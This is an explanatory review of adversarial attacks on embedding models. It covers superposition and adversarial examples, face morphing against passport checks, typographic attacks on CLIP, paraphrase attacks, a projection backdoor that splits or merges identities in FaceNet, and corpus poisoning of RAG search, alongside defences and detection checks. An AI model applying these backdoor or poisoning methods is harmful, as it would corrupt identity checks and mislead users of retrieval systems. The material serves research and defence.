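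In a linear network, much of this agreement follows from the mathematics. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so when one wrong class dominates, the gradient has nearly the same direction as g. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradient are therefore a more informative test. On 90 classes, the attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs had a similarity of 0.79 with the formula, and the one based on random search had 0.55.

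When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Shi and colleagues object that this comparison also gives the network more capacity, so it does not isolate the effect of overlap. A further experiment partly answers them by holding the number of dimensions fixed and adding classes. The figures are the share of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack:

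| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily along each row, though adding classes also makes the task harder. Extra dimensions helped at every level of compression, but did not help without it.

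Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then had no effect on that class's inputs. The formula predicts this, because a direction perpendicular to both w_j and w_k has a dot product of zero with their difference.

### Why one attack can fool several networks

The same formula suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Suppose a second network has the same five arrows, all rotated by the same angle. If Q is the matrix for that rotation, the second network's version of g is

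(QE)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = Eᵀ QᵀQ (w_k − w_j) = Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

because QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. The best attack is therefore identical, although the two networks have different weights.

The order of the arrows matters. Suppose the second network arranges the classes around the circle in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Its best attack from class 0 to class 1 is (−1.81, 1.81, −1.12, 0, 1.12), which changes classes 2 and 4 in the opposite directions from the first network's attack. The first network's attack does not move the second network's embedding, because the contributions of the five numbers cancel exactly.

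To test what leads two networks to the same order, Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data, and compared pairs of networks that started from different random weights. Classes that often occur together interfere with each other most often, so training should arrange them to keep that interference low. The more such patterns the data contain, the fewer arrangements keep it low.

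| Evidence in the training data | Attacks that also fooled the second network |
|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring tend to occur together | 98% |

The arrangements converged in the same way. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables of cosine similarities was 0.18 with independent evidence, 0.47 with pairs and 0.92 with the ring.

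### Image classifiers

Photographs are a harder test, because many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the embedding. Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and inserted a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the class directions.

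The experiment compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. The first estimates how much the change to the picture raises or lowers each class's score. The second predicts this from the class directions alone, as wᵢ · (w_k − w_j), where i is the class being scored, j is the source class and k is the target. Both lists omit the source and target classes, because the aim of the attack already determines how their scores change. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

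| Dimensions | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation fell as the layer widened, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other types of network showed the same trend. One of them, ResNet-50, was at least 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every width, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

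Part of the trend comes from the measurement itself, however. For small changes, the first list is approximately the dot product of each class direction with the embedding's movement. An embedding has fewer ways to move from one class to another in two dimensions than in ten, so the two lists are more likely to agree in two dimensions.

The accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with the idea that overlapping class directions cause most of the vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 dimensions to 10 sharply reduced the overlap but hardly changed this accuracy. Of the pictures that the network normally classified correctly, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with 2 dimensions and only 15% with 10. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose along with ordinary accuracy, so a general lack of capacity cannot explain the low accuracy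 under attack. That is a fair conclusion, but something other than overlap in the last layer must also be making these networks vulnerable. It could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure.

Weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step, can also compress a network's embeddings without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with embeddings of 384 numbers and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced this count from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary training settings may therefore create vulnerability by accident. Attacks followed the overlaps more closely, but these figures don't measure whether more attacks succeeded.

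Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights arranged their class directions similarly, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example. This fits the explanation that attacks transfer between networks because the networks share class directions. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other pictures, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. Shared class directions would not explain transfer between networks like these.

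### Rival explanations

**Linearity.** In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector for one category scores a picture by multiplying each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 2/255, or about 0.008, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 2.4. If the direction of each shift were random, the score would typically change by about 0.04.

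This detector has a single direction, so it has no superposition, yet a change that a person would barely notice can alter its output. Adversarial examples therefore don't require superposition. Stevinson and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary, with linearity allowing small changes to add up and interference determining which changes add up to a different class.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that do predict the category but that a small change can erase or reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the main 2019 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They altered photographs until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary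 photographs with useful accuracy, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories.

Interference could produce the same result. In the five-class example, the best attacks that move inputs from the other four classes to class 1 add an average of 1.25 to the evidence for class 1 and 0.39 to the evidence for each of its two neighbours, and subtract an average of 1.01 from the evidence for each of the other two classes. A new network trained on such examples could correctly learn that evidence for class 1 indicates class 1.

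Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that the data do not explain. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. Some changes made the attacked network err but had almost no effect on the others, and these were most common among the smallest changes. When the researchers designed examples not to transfer, slight flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original label 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time under the same treatment. An unusual arrangement of features in one network could cause such isolated errors, as in the 5% case above, but nobody has established that it does.

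In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to ordinary pictures, so the shortest path across it is almost perpendicular to it. In the linear network above, the boundary between classes j and k in embedding space is perpendicular to w_k − w_j, so superposition helps determine its orientation.

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports experimental support for this, including attacks that aim at a particular category. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that a network's categories are too large. They started from pictures of random noise and adjusted them until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned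 them to a chosen category with more than 90% confidence. The resulting pictures had an effective dimension, measured by participation ratio, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. They argue that if a category extends in almost every direction, every picture must be close to it.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had categories that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random pictures. But these two measurements overlap, because random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a small adjustment is enough to move noise into a category, the adjusted pictures will still vary in nearly all of those dimensions. A high participation ratio, which measures the category's dimensions, therefore partly reflects how close the category is to random pictures. This account also doesn't predict which other classes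 an attack will affect, whereas the interference formula does.

### What adversarial training changes

The most common defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got every picture wrong when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the most robust adversarially trained network still classified 71% correctly. The robust network's categories had a participation ratio of about 250, far below 3,060 but well above that of real photographs.

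If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested this in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition developed. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks used in training had 80% of the input's length.

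*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments to networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurred, since rarer features can share dimensions with less error. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In one pair of networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

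As an exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped for a time when the networks began to place features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though superposition was increasing. Robust networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number, which fits the formula.

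Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that attacks can easily disrupt, leaving fewer to share its dimensions. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were 30 times as strong as the other 70. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels. The set-up made this outcome very likely, because the permitted attacks were several times as large as the entire value of a weak feature, so a network under attack could hardly have used those features.

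Results from image classifiers are more mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned list. The count gives more weight to features the network uses heavily. In small networks that sorted pictures into two categories, adversarial training raised the count to as much as twice its original value, but with ten categories the count fell by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the later layers gained up to four times as many.

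Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to give up some of its features. They therefore reject the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. Their method counts features but does not show which ones overlap. In principle, a network could add features and still become more robust if the new overlaps had little effect on the margins between classes.

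### How much superposition explains

Gorton and Lewis make the strongest claim for superposition, that it may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it can explain all the main facts about these examples, including why the changes look like noise and why adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. On their account, the changes look like noise because they alter many features whose only connection is that they share directions with the target.

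Their evidence from real networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet-18 and found that, with the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings of more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as the original pictures did, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once. But they could not change superposition directly in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, and they acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

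Shi and colleagues are not convinced that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. They point out that adversarial training could make embeddings easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition, and that Bereska and colleagues' method gave a different answer. Their more basic objection, to the work of Stevinson and colleagues, is that the formula for the best attack holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so it cannot by itself establish that superposition is the cause. The experiments on image classifiers also examined only the class directions in the last layer, not the features in earlier layers.

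The small networks do show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. In those tasks, the correct answer is always known, the inputs contain no fragile patterns, and the networks without compression are just as linear as the others. Attacks appeared only when the classes had to share dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may be superposition in one network and something else in another.

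To find out how much superposition matters in a large network, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between its features without changing its size or its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and then test whether attacks became harder. Shi and colleagues list this as an open question. Testing attacks on photographs is also difficult because an attack counts as adversarial only if a person would still give the original answer, which is harder to check than which of five numbers is the largest.

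## How recognition systems are made to merge, split or confuse identities

The attacks described so far move an input from one category to another. A face-recognition system may have no categories, only a threshold for how close two embeddings must be to match. An attacker can merge two identities by moving their embeddings close enough to match, or split one identity by moving embeddings of the same person too far apart to match. The attacker can do either by altering the inputs or the model's weights.

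### Giving one picture the embedding of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a picture can keep its appearance while taking on the internal vector of an unrelated picture. They started from a source picture, whose appearance they wanted to keep, and a guide picture, whose vector they wanted to copy. If φ(x) is the vector that picture x produces at a chosen layer, they searched for the x that minimises

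‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖²

while no colour value in x differs from the source by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A person can hardly notice such a change, and the altered pictures showed no visible trace of the guide.

The main target was a late layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The search did not use category labels, but in a test on 100 random pairs of pictures, the network never gave an altered picture the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours among the training pictures, so a similarity search would have returned the same top results for both. The copied vectors lay among those of natural pictures, so looking for unusual embeddings is not a reliable defence.

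The attack was less precise against networks it was not designed for, which misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually not as the guide's category. An attacker could therefore cause some errors without the target's weights, but largely needed them to imitate a chosen picture. Sabour and colleagues tested object and scene classifiers that are now a decade old, and did not test face recognition.

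### One photograph for two people

Face morphing needs no access to a model. Phone apps and desktop programs can blend photographs of two people into one picture, called a morph, that resembles both. If a passport office accepts the morph, both people may be able to travel on one genuine passport. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for NIST, that the picture can look enough like either traveller to convince a border officer, and that face-recognition software can calculate a similarity high enough to let either one through.

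For example, suppose the centroids of two people's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the morph's embedding lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The morph has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each centroid, although the centroids have a similarity of zero with each other. This is the failure of transitivity described in the first section, except that someone has made the middle face deliberately.

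Real photographs also vary. If the morph and a live photograph each lie 30 degrees from these positions, in unrelated directions, their similarity is 0.53. Two ordinary photographs of one person that vary by the same amount have a similarity of 0.75. A threshold between these values would reject the morph, but age, injury and poor cameras can lower the similarity of genuine pairs to the same range. The embedding of a blended picture may not lie exactly halfway between those of the two originals, so some morphs match only one of the two people, or neither.

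NIST's ongoing *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the share of morphs that match both of the people blended into them, at a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. In slides NIST presented in 2022, one algorithm missed fewer than 1% of genuine pairs and matched both people to 24% of morphs. Another missed 2.4% of genuine pairs and matched both people to 11% of morphs.

In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop that the most accurate algorithms were still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, the leading developers had greatly reduced their miss rates on ordinary photographs but made little or no progress on morphs. One likely reason is that software must tolerate large differences to recognise a traveller from a photograph taken nine years earlier,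 and a morph may fall within that tolerance. NIST hopes that algorithms able to distinguish twins would also resist morphs.

People often fail to spot morphs too. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the same workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of morphs made from equal parts of two faces, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Explaining morphs to the observers improved their performance by only 10%. Robertson recommends choosing border staff with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

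### Detecting morphs

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd edges around the iris and nostrils. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs, the best detectors find up to 100% of morphs made with software that was represented in their training data. For morphs made with other software, the figure can fall well below 40%, according to NIST.

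A differential detector compares the photograph being checked with a second one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. It usually uses face recognition to look for a mismatch of identity rather than for traces of one editing method. The best find 72–90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. The leading one Ngan described in 2026 finds about 72% while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs.

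Even a 1% false alarm rate can mean many false alarms. Nobody knows how common morphs are, but suppose one traveller in 10,000 uses one. Among a million travellers, this detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and also flag about 10,000 honest people, or 139 for every morph it caught. NIST's published ranking compares detectors at a stricter setting, which flags 0.3% of genuine photographs. This setting would cut the false alarms to about 3,000, but the detector would miss more morphs.

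Ngan and Grother therefore advise each agency to choose a setting that fits its risk and staffing. A passport office that expects few morphs can limit alarms to the number its reviewers can investigate each day. A service that enrols people remotely may prefer a more sensitive setting and send anyone it flags to an office for a new photograph. Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that false alarms would not delay travellers.

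When a detector flags a passport at a border, Ngan and Grother recommend taking a second, high-quality photograph of the traveller. Officers can then compare three similarity scores: the passport against the gate photograph, the passport against the new photograph, and the two live photographs against each other. The two live photographs should score highest. If the passport is much less than ten years old and still scores far below the normal range against the new photograph, it may contain a morph. Officers can also look for a scar, a mole or an ear shape that appears in only one of the pictures, or compare fingerprints if the passport stores them.

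Passport offices can also use their existing face-search software to look for morphs. When someone renews a passport with a genuine photograph, a search of past applications should return that person's earlier pictures with very high similarity scores. A morph should return pictures of one or both of the people blended into it, with high but noticeably lower scores.

The most effective defence is to keep morphs out of passports. Ngan and Grother recommend that staff photograph applicants in person, or that certified photographers send pictures directly to the agency. When applicants supply their own pictures, an altered file can enter the system before any border check. Traditional border and immigration work uncovered the known cases, so they give little idea of how many went unnoticed.

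### Written labels

A typographic attack places misleading words in a picture. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that CLIP, which embeds pictures and text in one space, could label an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was stuck to it. This counts as an adversarial example even though the words are visible, because a person would see an apple with a label on it.

CLIP's training helps to explain the mistake. Pictures on the web often contain words that also occur in their captions, such as a brand name on a box. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to its caption's embedding, so it can teach the network to place a picture near the words written in it. The loss doesn't require the network to distinguish a picture of an iPod from a picture containing the word "iPod".

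A small shift in an image's embedding can be enough to change the label CLIP chooses. Suppose the image of the apple has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the caption "an apple" and 0.20 with "an iPod". At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP's formula gives "an apple" a probability of 99.97% if these are the only two choices. If the paper label raises the similarity with "an iPod" to 0.30 and the similarity with "an apple" stays the same, "an iPod" now has a probability of 88%.

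A developer can try to stop a model from identifying objects by misleading labels by adding pictures of mislabelled objects to the training data, or by covering any writing before the model embeds the picture. Covering the writing also removes information that some tasks need, such as the name on a medicine bottle. We can't infer from the 2021 experiment how often current models make this mistake, and a model that reads well may be better able to distinguish a label from the object it is attached to.

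### Reversing judgments about pairs

In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to split and merge identities at the same time by making matching pairs look different and different pairs look alike. Their main target was MarkMatch, a system that compares pen marks on ballots to detect when one person has filled in several ballots. It represents each image of a mark as a vector of 64 numbers and compares the vectors by cosine similarity.

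The attack uses a second network, a generator, to produce a small change to a picture. Each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the total change was also limited. Zhao and colleagues trained the generator by passing altered pairs through MarkMatch and adjusting the generator to lower the similarity of same-hand pairs and raise that of different-hand pairs. This required access to MarkMatch's weights. After training, the generator could alter a new picture in a single step, without using MarkMatch or the picture it would be compared with.

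The table converts the reported scores back to cosine similarities. MarkMatch's threshold corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39.

| | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, same hand | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Average similarity, different hands | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Correct verdicts | 95.4% | 38.6% |

On average, the attack made marks by different hands more alike than marks by the same hand. But the average similarity of the different-hand pairs stayed below the threshold, so the attack was probably better at splitting identities than at merging them. It still caused some merging. The test had about equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so an accuracy of 38.6% means that MarkMatch accepted at least about 23% of the different-hand pairs, even if it rejected every same-hand pair.

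Other methods reduced accuracy less. One that used the model's gradients to adjust each picture separately reduced it to 66.0%, and a black-box method that made 428 queries for each pair reduced it only to 91.9%. The generator also reduced the accuracy of three systems that compare handwritten signatures, from 97–100% to 32–50%.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues applied random transformations to the pictures before comparing them. This raised accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 48.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.4% to 93.9%.

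Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the conclusion that an attack trained on pairs does more harm to a system that judges pairs than to a classifier. They also argue that systems based on similarity have a fundamentally different weakness from classifiers, but in both kinds of system a small change to the input moves the embedding a long way. The set-up also favoured the attacker, who altered both pictures in every pair. At a border gate, a traveller might tamper with the passport photograph but would not normally be able to edit the live picture. Zhao and colleagues did not test pairs with only one altered picture, nor did they test faces.

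### Paraphrases that separate two models

An attacker can reword a sentence without changing its meaning, though the change is visible. "Profits rose by 5%" and "Profits were up 5%" should lead to the same decision in any system that processes financial news. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses how such rewording can affect two models differently. A reference model measures whether the meaning has stayed the same, and the attacker looks for wording that barely moves the reference model's embedding but moves the target model's embedding a long way.

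Their theory treats a small rewording as a vector u, whose coordinates say how far the text moves in each of several directions. For small changes, the squared movement is approximately uᵀBu in the reference model and uᵀAu in the target, where the matrices B and A record how sensitive each model is to each direction. If the reference embedding may move by at most η, the attacker's problem is to

maximise uᵀAu, subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

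The answer is η²λ, where λ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, meaning the largest possible ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu.

Suppose a text can be reworded in two directions. A unit step in the first moves the reference embedding by 2 and the target embedding by 1. A unit step in the second moves the reference by 0.5 and the target by 3. Assume the two movements are perpendicular in both models, and let η be 0.1. The attacker can take only 0.05 of a step in the first direction, which moves the target by 0.05, but can take 0.2 of a step in the second, which moves it by 0.6. The ratio λ for the second direction is (3/0.5)² = 36, and 0.1 × √36 also gives 0.6.

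A large movement of the target model's embedding changes the label only if it is towards the boundary between two labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore divide the embedding's distance from that boundary by the most it can move towards the boundary for each unit of movement in the reference model's embedding. If the distance is 0.3 and the greatest movement is 2, the adjusted margin is 0.15. This margin estimates how far the reference embedding must move before the label changes, so a small margin indicates a vulnerable sentence.

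They tested the theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and used a version of Sentence-BERT as the reference model. They took 190 sentences from a standard collection, all of which FinBERT had labelled correctly and the human annotators had labelled unanimously. Of these, 185 had usable paraphrases, typically about 35 each.

The adjusted margin was good at ranking sentences by vulnerability. If we compare a sentence whose label could be changed by a paraphrase within a typical distance with one whose label could not, the first has the smaller adjusted margin 91% of the time. The adjusted margin was much worse at predicting how many sentences would change label. At the largest distances tested, the theory predicted that 97% were vulnerable, but the actual paraphrases changed the labels of only about 39%.

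The gap arises partly because the theory extends a straight-line approximation too far. It also arises because a few dozen paraphrases explore very little of the space, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is safe. The paraphrases' largest movements were also mostly sideways, with the greatest squared movement in any direction typically about 30 times the greatest squared movement towards the boundary.

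These results suggest using the adjusted margin to select doubtful sentences for human review, not as a guarantee. The results also depend on how well the reference model represents meaning. If it places two sentences with different meanings close together, a change of label between them may be correct, and only human readers can decide.

### Altering the model instead of the input

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it make mistakes only on cases an attacker has chosen. Many backdoors need a trigger, such as a pattern in the picture or a particular pair of glasses. Zehavi and colleagues designed one for face recognition that works without a trigger, on ordinary photographs of the chosen people.

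It relies on projection, which removes one direction from a space. If x is a vector of length 1, projecting a vector v along x gives

P(v) = v − (v · x) x

Removing a direction x from every embedding deletes each embedding's component along x and leaves embeddings perpendicular to x unchanged. FaceNet places each person's pictures in a narrow cone, and different people's cones are nearly perpendicular, so removing one well-chosen direction can affect one or two people and almost nobody else.

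To split a person's identity, the attacker removes the direction of that person's centroid from the embeddings. Suppose the centroid points along (0, 0, 1), and two photographs of the person have the embeddings (0.3, 0, 0.95) and (0, 0.3, 0.95). Their cosine similarity is 0.91 because they share a large last coordinate. The projection sets that coordinate to zero, which leaves (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0). These are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero and the photographs no longer match.

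To merge two people, the attacker removes the difference between their centroids. Take (1, 0, 0) for one person, (0, 1, 0) for another and (0, 0, 1) for a third. The difference between the first two is (1, −1, 0), or (0.71, −0.71, 0) when scaled to length 1. The dot product of (1, 0, 0) with this direction is 0.71, so the projection gives

(1, 0, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 0)

The same calculation also turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third person's vector is perpendicular to the difference, so it stays at (0, 0, 1). The system can no longer tell the first two people apart, but it still distinguishes both from the third.

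Merging produces a cone wider than either original, because it shortens the centroids from 1 to 0.71 while most of the variation among each person's photographs keeps its size. If two photographs of one person each lie 30 degrees from the centroid, the angle between them typically grows from 41 to 53 degrees. Some photographs of the same person may then fail to match. Zehavi and colleagues describe a further linear adjustment that narrows the merged cone.

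The last layer of a face model usually multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a projection is also a matrix. An attacker can therefore combine the two into one matrix of the same size, without adding layers or training the model further. The attacker needs the model's weights and some photographs of the chosen people, but not the photographs the eventual user will have on file.

### What the altered models did

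Zehavi and colleagues tested the backdoors on the public version of FaceNet described earlier, whose accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 99.35%. They used 90% of each chosen person's photographs to calculate the projection and the rest to test it, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random choices.

One attack altered a model to split the identities of ten celebrities, one at a time. Depending on the celebrity, the altered model failed to match 97.02–98.31% of the photo pairs that showed the same person. The attack also merged four pairs of people who look very different. The model judged Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson to be the same person in 98.47% of the photo pairs that combined them, and the rate was at least 98.14% for each of the other three merges.

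The backdoors had little effect on recognition accuracy for other people. In 12 of the 22 experiments with a single backdoor, that accuracy fell by less than 0.05 percentage points or rose slightly. The largest loss across all 22 was 0.19 points.

Several backdoors can also coexist in one model. With all ten celebrities split, the success rate for each was still at least 96.39%, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%. Attackers don't need to know about the other backdoors to add their own, so separate attackers could modify the same file at different times.

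### Checking a downloaded model

Each projection lowers the rank of the last layer's weight matrix by one. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can vary. In the merging example, every output has equal first and second coordinates, so the outputs vary in two dimensions instead of three. Ordinary training is noisy enough that a last layer with 512 outputs should have rank 512. A developer can calculate the rank without any photographs, and an unexplained loss of rank is a reason to reject the model. A model that passes this check may still have been altered, because an attacker can disguise the change.

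The usual accuracy test can miss a model's failure on one person. The model can still score 99.3% on thousands of others, and the test may not include that person at all. For their experiments on randomly chosen people, Zehavi and colleagues excluded anyone who appeared in the collection used to measure general accuracy.

A model's source therefore matters. Zehavi and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a public face model, alters its last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples from their own task. Many retrain only the last layer, so a change confined to it would look normal.

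A developer can compare a file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one published by the model's original maker. A match confirms that nobody has altered the file since its publication, but doesn't show that the maker was honest. This check also can't verify a fine-tuned version, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original. It is safer to get the original weights from a trusted source and fine-tune them in-house.

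Organisations can also test how a model handles the people who matter most to them. If a watch list holds several photographs of each person, the operator can check that they still match one another. A failed match could reveal a split identity. Comparing the photographs of different people on the list could reveal a merged pair, but only if both people are on it. The operator can also run the same photographs through a second model from an unrelated source, because a backdoor in one model should make the two give different results for the chosen person. None of these tests can prove that a model has no backdoor.

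### From FaceNet to current systems

The same change may also work on face models other than FaceNet. It requires a last layer that applies a matrix, embeddings of each person's photographs that form a narrow cone, and different people's cones that are nearly perpendicular to each other. ArcFace and similar losses encourage this arrangement, but Zehavi and colleagues tested only one network design, with two sets of weights.

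The choice of threshold matters as well. They set theirs to give the most correct verdicts on a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. The test has only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure the false match rate of one in 10,000 that NIST uses in its work on morphs. Their results on the harder test with lookalikes, where the best threshold is stricter, suggest what a more demanding system might do:

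| Weights trained on | Different-person pairs in the test | Success in splitting | Success in merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Ordinary | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| VGGFace2 | Lookalikes | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Ordinary | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Lookalikes | 99.53% | 67.52% |

A stricter match threshold makes it harder to merge two people's identities but slightly easier to split one person's. At a border gate, it would make it harder to pass with someone else's passport, but a camera network using the same altered model would still lose track of the person the attacker wanted to hide.

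Commercial systems may also use several models at once, or keep their weights where outsiders cannot replace them. These measures make the backdoor harder to install, but they do not change the geometry that makes it work. To find out how vulnerable current systems are, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on recent models, using the thresholds operators use and passport and camera photographs instead of pictures of celebrities.

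## How one stored item can capture many searches

A single planted item in a search system can appear in the results of thousands of unrelated searches, whereas a backdoor in a face model affects one or two people. This can happen because dense retrieval ranks items only by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, and some positions in embedding space are fairly close to almost every other embedding.

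### From stored vectors to a chatbot's answer

To set up a dense retrieval system, its operator splits the documents into passages, embeds each passage and saves the embeddings in a vector database, which is built to find nearest neighbours quickly. For each query, the system returns the k passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding. Large databases use an index that skips most of the comparisons and still finds nearly all the best matches.

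In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot adds these passages to the language model's input before answering. A high similarity score doesn't show who wrote a passage or whether it is true, but RAG systems treat retrieved passages as trusted, as Pathak and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Global Gating Is Enough*.

Anyone who can add to the collection can therefore try to influence the answers, an attack researchers call corpus poisoning. Outsiders can often add items, because many systems index web pages, forum posts, customers' messages or shared files. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which one document made Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently give false answers. A document like that only needs to appear in searches on its own subject, whereas a hub appears in searches on many subjects.

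### Why the centre attracts searches

To measure hubness, take a set of queries and let N_k(x) be the number of them that have item x among their k nearest neighbours. If there are Q queries and N stored items, the average of N_k is kQ/N. A hub is an item whose count is far above that average.

Central positions produce high counts. Take n vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Any two of them are √2, or 1.41, apart. Their centroid c has a dot product of 1/n with each vector and a squared length of 1/n, so its squared distance from any vector x in the set is

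‖x − c‖² = 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n

With 1,000 vectors, the distance is 0.9995. An item stored at the centroid would be the nearest neighbour of every vector in the set, although it resembles none of them in particular.

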